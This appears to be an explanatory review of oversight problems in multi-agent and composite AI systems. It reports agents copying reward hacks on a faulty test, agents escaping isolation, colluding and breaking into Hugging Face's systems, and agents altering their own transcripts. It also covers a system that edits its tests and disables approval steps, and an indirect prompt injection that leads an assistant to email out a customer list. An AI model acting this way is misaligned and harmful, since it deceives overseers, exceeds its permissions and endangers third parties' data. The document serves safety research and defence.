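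Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a better harness would help. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate on a small set of programming tasks from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. A separate change raised it to 40.6 per cent by letting work end only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with all the review comments. The model stayed the same, so the original harness caused some of the failures. Most tasks still failed, even with these changes. The proportions in the table come from older models and frameworks, and would probably be different for stronger models, which are likely to repeat fewer steps and follow task descriptions better.

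The categories don't fit every case found in later work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied them to agents that estimated probabilities. Two cases fit the categories. In one, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In the other, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. A third case, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, matched no single category.

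*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy of failures in multi-round discussions that end in a wrong answer. It allows several labels for one failure, because several causes often interact. This seems more realistic than allowing only one. In the login case, for example, one agent withheld information and the other failed to ask for it.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

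Developers can't determine which component to repair from the kind of failure alone. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failed run as the earliest decisive error. An agent's action at a given step is a decisive error if replacing that action with a correct one would have made the run succeed.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Accuracy also fell as the logs got longer. The task is hard for people too, since the annotators spent many hours on it and sometimes disagreed.

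The definition causes some of the difficulty. Suppose one agent adds up the wrong column and another later reports the total in the wrong currency. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong answer, so by this definition the run has no decisive error. If a checker misses a mistake it should have caught, correcting either the mistake or the check would have saved the run. The earlier agent then gets the blame, even if the checker would be much easier to improve.

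The definition also limits the cause to the agents' actions, although the harness may have made the right action impossible. While auditing their own harness, Rabanser's team found that agents had failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because a software library was missing. Replacing the model would not have fixed these failures. The audit also found that agents could sometimes get the benchmark's answers through a file that the harness had left readable, so some successes didn't reflect the model's ability.

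Progress since 2025 has been uneven. In tests on Who&When published in 2026, existing methods still found the exact step that caused a failure at most 16.6 per cent of the time, even though the models used included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews newer approaches. One of these, AgenTracer, is a model with 8 billion parameters, trained partly on failed runs replayed with a changed step and partly on runs with errors inserted on purpose, so that the cause is known. The review argues that such methods rely mostly on logs of what happened and neglect which agents could communicate with which.

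Failures are easier to attribute when logs record what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Many logs contain only what each agent wrote, which isn't enough to tell whether an agent ignored a requirement or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces a benchmark whose logs contain both, and reports that including what each agent received improved attribution accuracy by up to 76.5 per cent.

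The most encouraging result of 2026 comes from *Verifying the Verifiers*, which describes AutoTriage. In this system, a model runs code and tests in a sandbox to decide whether a run failed because of the agent or because the benchmark task was defective. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its agreement with human judgments reached a kappa of 0.833, close to the agreement between people. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and produced plausible but false excuses for the agent. The result shows that a strong model with tools can investigate failures well, but deciding between agent and task is much easier than finding one bad step among a hundred.

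### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether deliberate rule-breaking can pass from one agent to another, as the mistakes described above can. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with preregistered designs and predictions, on 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

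Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong value the test required.

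In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code, usually with a label. The harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model behind about 80 per cent of the agents. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
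|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The sentence in the third row explains how cheating began without any example. In teams that started with an empty record, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. When Vaid removed the sentence, 4 of 68 did.

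Agents may copy the cheat because they treat the "accepted" label as permission, or because they learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same code much more often when it was labelled accepted than when it was rejected, unlabelled or reversed by an audit, which supports the first explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled rejected, which permission alone can't easily explain. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

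Warnings from honest agents worked best before the harness had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no agent's work was labelled accepted. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

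On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread of cheating depends a good deal on the problem, and the 44 per cent isn't a general rate. Cheating carried over to new problems mainly when agents continued in the same conversation. In that case, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

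Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Anthropic models, because Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the experiments used programming problems with a single bad test. The results are good evidence that exposure causes copying in this setting, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

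A test of a single agent would miss most of this because the shared record is part of the agent's input, and in such a test there isn't one. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings, yet the rate of cheating was 7 per cent in one and 94 per cent in the other. Even an accurate measurement of the 7 per cent would give a misleading idea of the risk. If 16 agents each cheat independently at that rate, the chance that at least one does so is

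1 − 0.93^16 ≈ 0.69

If one agent cheats in a way that passes the visible tests, the automatic check accepts the cheat and the other agents see it in the record. A rare act by one agent can become the group's normal behaviour within a round or two.

Testing the other components separately wouldn't reveal the problem either. The check correctly reports which code passes the tests, and the record correctly shows what teammates submitted. Someone inspecting the check might notice the faulty test, but would have no reason to expect that one accepted cheat would lead most of a team to cheat. Vaid had to show agents other agents' graded work to find that out, and recommends that evaluations of frontier models do the same.

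## Oversight when no single component holds the capability

Developers usually test a model before they release it, but other people can later add tools, a better harness or more agents. The test results may then no longer apply to the system people use, even though the weights are the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2 per cent of the tasks in a mobile programming benchmark with one harness and 12 per cent with another. The sixfold ratio is very uncertain because it compares one solved task with six, and the two harnesses didn't have equal computing budgets. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5 per cent of the hard tasks with a harness made for the benchmark and 6.7 per cent with a general-purpose one.

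In a safety test, underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them, because a developer may release a model whose harmful abilities appear only in a better harness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research finding that better prompting, tools and similar techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

### How evaluators choose a harness

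The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains that most of these measurements use one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe uses one model call to advise on strategy, several to propose actions and several more to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

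In tests in February 2026, METR found no statistically significant difference between two commercial coding harnesses and the ReAct and Triframe harnesses, although critics had suspected that commercial harnesses would do much better. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

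The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them for a user who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR thinks small changes to its set-up could improve the results moderately. The comparison is good evidence that a simple harness was adequate for measuring these two models on METR's tasks. It doesn't cover large groups of agents or future harnesses.

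AISI studied how the token budget affects agents' success in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a tool that compressed their history so they could keep working. They solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens.

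AISI can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness rather than the model, although newer models gained more from large budgets in the same type of harness. In July 2026 AISI reported that fixed budgets can also lead evaluators to underestimate what systems can do in software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare. A low score at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a system is incapable of something. Evaluators can make such scores more useful by publishing the harness, the tools, the token limit and the scores at several budgets.

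### Better coordination among unchanged agents

A harness can also change what a group can do. Tomašev and colleagues argued that a new controller could suddenly make a network of limited agents much more capable. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how coordination could appear in this way without any change to the agents.

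In the model, pairs of agents repeatedly play a game in which each chooses "go" or "defer". If both go, each loses 1 point, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that can't be told apart end up choosing at random with equal odds, for an average of (−1 + 6 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.5 points each. If every pair can agree on who goes, the average rises to 4.

Roles can form when agents see a summary of one another's past behaviour. An agent that has gone slightly more often than its partner goes again, which makes its record more distinctive. The strength of this feedback is the product of how long records last, how well agents can interpret them, how clearly the platform transmits them and how strongly a shared convention links records to roles. Small differences between agents fade when this product is below 1 and grow into separate roles when it is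 above 1. As a simplified illustration, a difference that shrinks to 0.9 of its size each round is about half a per cent of its original size after 50 rounds, while one that grows by a factor of 1.1 each round is about 117 times its original size.

Because the four factors multiply, a platform could push a group over the threshold just by making records easier to read, and a test of any single agent would give the same result before and after. Puelma Touzel also proposes a warning system based on how agents' records vary together below the threshold. This pattern indicates which roles will appear and whether they will appear gradually or all at once. The work is theory supported by simulation. Its agents do no more than settle into lasting, complementary roles in a simple game, which is far from general intelligence, and nobody has yet shown that groups of deployed language models have such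 a threshold.

Coordination can also be harmful when every agent behaves as its developer intended. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided up products among themselves or reduced competition without being told to collude. Each agent pursued its assigned goal of making a profit, so an audit of one agent would find nothing wrong. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that people can carry out harmful tasks by combining models that each count as safe on their own.

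### Acting with someone else's authority

A composite system can do harm without any unusual ability if it has the wrong permissions. Suppose the shop owner from the spreadsheet example also lets the assistant send email. One customer has typed an instruction in the "comments" column for any AI reading the file to send the customer list to an outside address. The harness puts the owner's request and the customer's instruction into the same prompt, and the model may follow both. If it does, the email program sends the list because the request comes from the owner's account.

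Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The file reader returned the text accurately and the email program carried out an authorized user's command, so testing either tool alone would reveal no fault. The customer never had permission to read the list, but the assistant did, and it used that permission to act on the customer's text. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported case of this kind in the code editor Cursor, where the agent could operate a database and could act on text from outside users with its own authority.

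In what Gertler and colleagues call a rug-pull attack, somebody changes a tool after a user has approved it, and the new version keeps the approval. Permissions therefore need to apply to a particular version of a tool.

### Defences outside the model

Developers first tried training models to ignore malicious instructions or adding filters to detect them. Researchers later broke twelve of these defences by tailoring their attacks to each one, in most cases with success rates above 90 per cent. Much of the work since 2024 instead uses ordinary software to limit what the model can do, on the assumption that it will sometimes be fooled.

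*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and returns only the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules before making it.

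If the owner asks CaMeL to email the monthly totals to the accountant, the program might read the file, add up the amounts, find the accountant's address in the owner's contacts and send the message. The customer's sentence can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given that sentence. If a recipient's address had come from the comments column, the interpreter would detect this and could block the message or ask the owner. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this type of defence because the rules still apply after a model has followed an injected instruction.

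CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and it used nearly three times as many tokens. It also protects actions better than facts. A misleading comment could still make the second model misclassify a refund, and the owner would then send the accountant a wrong total. Requests such as "do what this supplier's email asks" are particularly hard, because the plan depends on untrusted text. The design patterns for secure agents in a 2025 paper quoted by Willison reflect a general trade-off. They constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", which removes some of the generality that makes composite systems useful.

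A simpler approach is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against such a policy, reduced the average success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent in a test with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. An attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the test used one weak model and one attack template, and stronger, computer-optimized attacks against the model remain untested. Evaluations of CaMeL and similar systems have mostly used fixed lists of attacks, the same method that once made the twelve broken defences look strong.

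Isolated execution also limits the damage, because a sandbox determines which files, networks and programs an agent's code can reach. Permissions determine what the agent may do there without asking. Gertler and colleagues stress that each can fail while the other works. An agent in a sealed sandbox can still delete the only copy of the owner's spreadsheet if the spreadsheet is inside. A rule that requires approval for every deletion is useless once a program has escaped the sandbox and no longer passes its requests through the harness.

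Asking a person to approve an agent's actions helps only if the requests are few enough to read. Some researchers therefore measure the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without approval while its security rules still hold. Tracking the origin of data can raise that share, because the system then needs to ask for approval only when untrusted text affects a consequential action.

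### The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended most of them to work alone and without internet access. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

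Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

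At first the agents mostly asked one another for help. Later they shared research notes, software, stolen credentials and ideas for cheating on the test. Some agents took charge of particular jobs and assigned work to others. One of these coordinators sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR picked 30 runs at random, and in 9 of them the agent had received work traceable to this coordinator. The group also developed signals for pausing or vetoing an action, but agents sometimes ignored these signals and disrupted each other's work.

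Many of the tasks the agents were trying to pass had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. The agents soon found a way to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the grader to check how they had got them. They entered Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for information about that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

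METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a long run. The best evidence comes from experiments in which one agent risked wrecking its own run so that others could learn from the result. A lone agent can't do this, because if its run fails, no other agent can use what it learned. But METR didn't run a single agent with the same total budget for comparison, and the group never found a general way to cheat the grader during the period METR studied. Individual agents also made the main breakthroughs against Hugging Face, so it is less clear that the intrusion required a group. The board certainly made the intrusion spread faster, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active there joined it.

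The incident also shows that an agent can mistake another agent's instruction for authorization. One agent stopped after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued, although the other agent had no right to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

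### What investigators could reconstruct

METR had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimates that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages on the board, and that it could see slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

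Agents had altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, so that the transcripts showed different commands from the ones that ran. All the cases METR found were obvious small tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise.

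OpenAI's follow-up provides the clearest evidence that safety depends on the harness. The company built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. Gertler and colleagues caution that this factor applies only to that test. Still, the result means that a model can look safe in the product customers use and behave very differently in a research harness. A developer has to test the model in the least protected arrangement it will run in, even if the developer uses that arrangement only internally.

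OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company hadn't switched on its monitors for these tests. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because engineers improved the monitoring after they knew what to look for.

### Who is responsible when the parts have different makers

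Several organizations contributed to the conditions for this incident. The shared service was another company's software and had flaws its makers didn't know about, and the benchmark included tasks that couldn't be solved. But OpenAI trained the models, chose the tools and ran the tests, so there was one obvious organization to investigate. In the shop owner's case, it is harder to know whom to investigate, because one company may have trained the model, another written the harness and a third supplied the email tool, while the owner granted the permissions.

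Three recent laws divide such duties differently.

| Law | Who has duties | What the duties depend on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; providers and deployers of AI systems | The model, and separately the system and its use |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The model the company trained |
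| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, above the same revenue | The model the company trained |

The EU AI Act comes closest to recognizing composite systems. Under one of its recitals, a model is an essential component of an AI system but isn't a system until other components, such as a user interface, are added. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore be the provider of the system, while the model's developer keeps separate duties. The heaviest duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring, and take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. For those uses, the provider must document how it integrated third-party tools and have written agreements with component suppliers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are mostly exempt from the agreements.

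Gertler and colleagues point out that neither the EU Act nor similar laws in Colorado and South Korea prescribe a common record of the harness. They propose one that lists which model ran with which tools, permissions and sandbox, and what changed during the run. This record would show which controls were active when an injection occurred, and so whose component lacked a safeguard, though it wouldn't prevent the injection.

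SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and the larger ones must also publish a safety framework. That framework must cover risks from internal use, which is relevant to the July incident because the agents were running inside OpenAI. The RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. A company that only writes a harness for someone else's frontier model has no duties as a developer under either law, even if its harness makes the system dangerous.

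SB 53 considers combinations in one place, its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Applying this exclusion would require determining how much the model contributed, which researchers find difficult. If a model and a tool could cause the harm only together, a court could reasonably find that both contributed materially.

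Tomašev and colleagues suggest handling harm by groups of agents on the model of company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity without first dividing the blame among its employees. Unlike a firm, a group of agents from several owners may have no assets or registered address and may exist for only a few hours. The proposal therefore also requires every agent to have an identity linked to a legal owner, and includes insurance to compensate victims when nobody can establish who was responsible.

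### Layers of protection for groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper by Tomašev and colleagues that sets out the patchwork AGI hypothesis, proposes these measures as part of a plan with four layers of safeguards for markets in which agents trade and delegate work.

The first layer is the design of the market itself. Agents have only controlled connections to the outside world, and people verify consequential actions. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent deposits a bond, which it loses if it behaves maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers automatically slow or stop activity when, for example, transactions suddenly increase. The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to malicious prompts and a reliable way to shut down the agent and any work it has delegated. In the third layer, monitors and independent human overseers look for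 collusion and for groups of agents whose combined abilities are growing quickly. The outer layer consists of laws, technical standards and insurance for the whole market.

Using several layers of safeguards helps most when they fail independently. Four safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous events would then all miss the same event only once in 10,000, compared with one in ten if they always miss the same events. Tomašev and colleagues state that their plan depends on failures being largely uncorrelated. That is doubtful when the agents, the automated monitors and the AI judges that decide on bonds may all run on similar models. METR had to consider this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate agents that included copies of the same model.

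Tomašev and colleagues concede several other problems. A market is valuable because its agents can affect the real world, but agents could also escape through any connection that allows this. They could overwhelm human reviewers with requests. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers will pay extra for certified agents. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so the plan keeps some thresholds secret. Whoever controls the market's central machinery could misuse it, and a sufficiently capable group of agents might seize it.

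Pierucci and colleagues developed their framework in response to this plan. They propose writing the rules as a graph that specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how evidence is recorded. The aim is to make following the rules each agent's best option, whatever goals it may have acquired in training. This could work well against collusion in an official marketplace. It would have helped less in July, when OpenAI's agents communicated through a service that nobody had designed for that purpose, because rules for a market's official channels don't cover other channels.

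### The case for separate parts

Dividing a capability among components may also make oversight easier. A harness can save the text messages that components send each other, whereas nobody can read a plan directly from a model's weights. A developer can also remove a component's access to a tool without retraining anything. Tomašev and colleagues think a multi-agent system may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers would regulate visible interactions instead of trying to align a hidden thought process.

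CaMeL's interpreter can guarantee that certain data never reaches certain tools, because all data passes through it. No comparable guarantee exists for a single model that reads everything and acts on it directly. The guarantee depends on the components having fixed connections and narrow roles, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how either of CaMeL's two models works.

The argument is weaker for groups of strong agents that decide for themselves whom to contact. In the July incident, the message board preserved a huge record, without which METR could hardly have reconstructed how the attack spread. But the messages were often too cryptic to interpret alone, so METR relied on the agents' private reasoning to explain their motives. Supporters of modularity hope overseers won't need to look inside the components for that kind of information. A log also helps prevent an attack only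 if someone reads it in time and can tell which of 70,000 messages matter. OpenAI's leadership didn't grasp the significance of the messages until after the attack, although one internal team had noticed such activity in late May.

Agents that can change their own harness can also weaken the restrictions on components. Gertler and colleagues describe a system that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might pass review on its own, but together they remove most of the oversight. To detect this, someone has to compare the current harness with the originally approved version, using a record that the agents can't alter. This safeguard is much easier to build for a modular system than for a single network, because a modular system's tools and permissions are separate settings that a program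 can list and compare.
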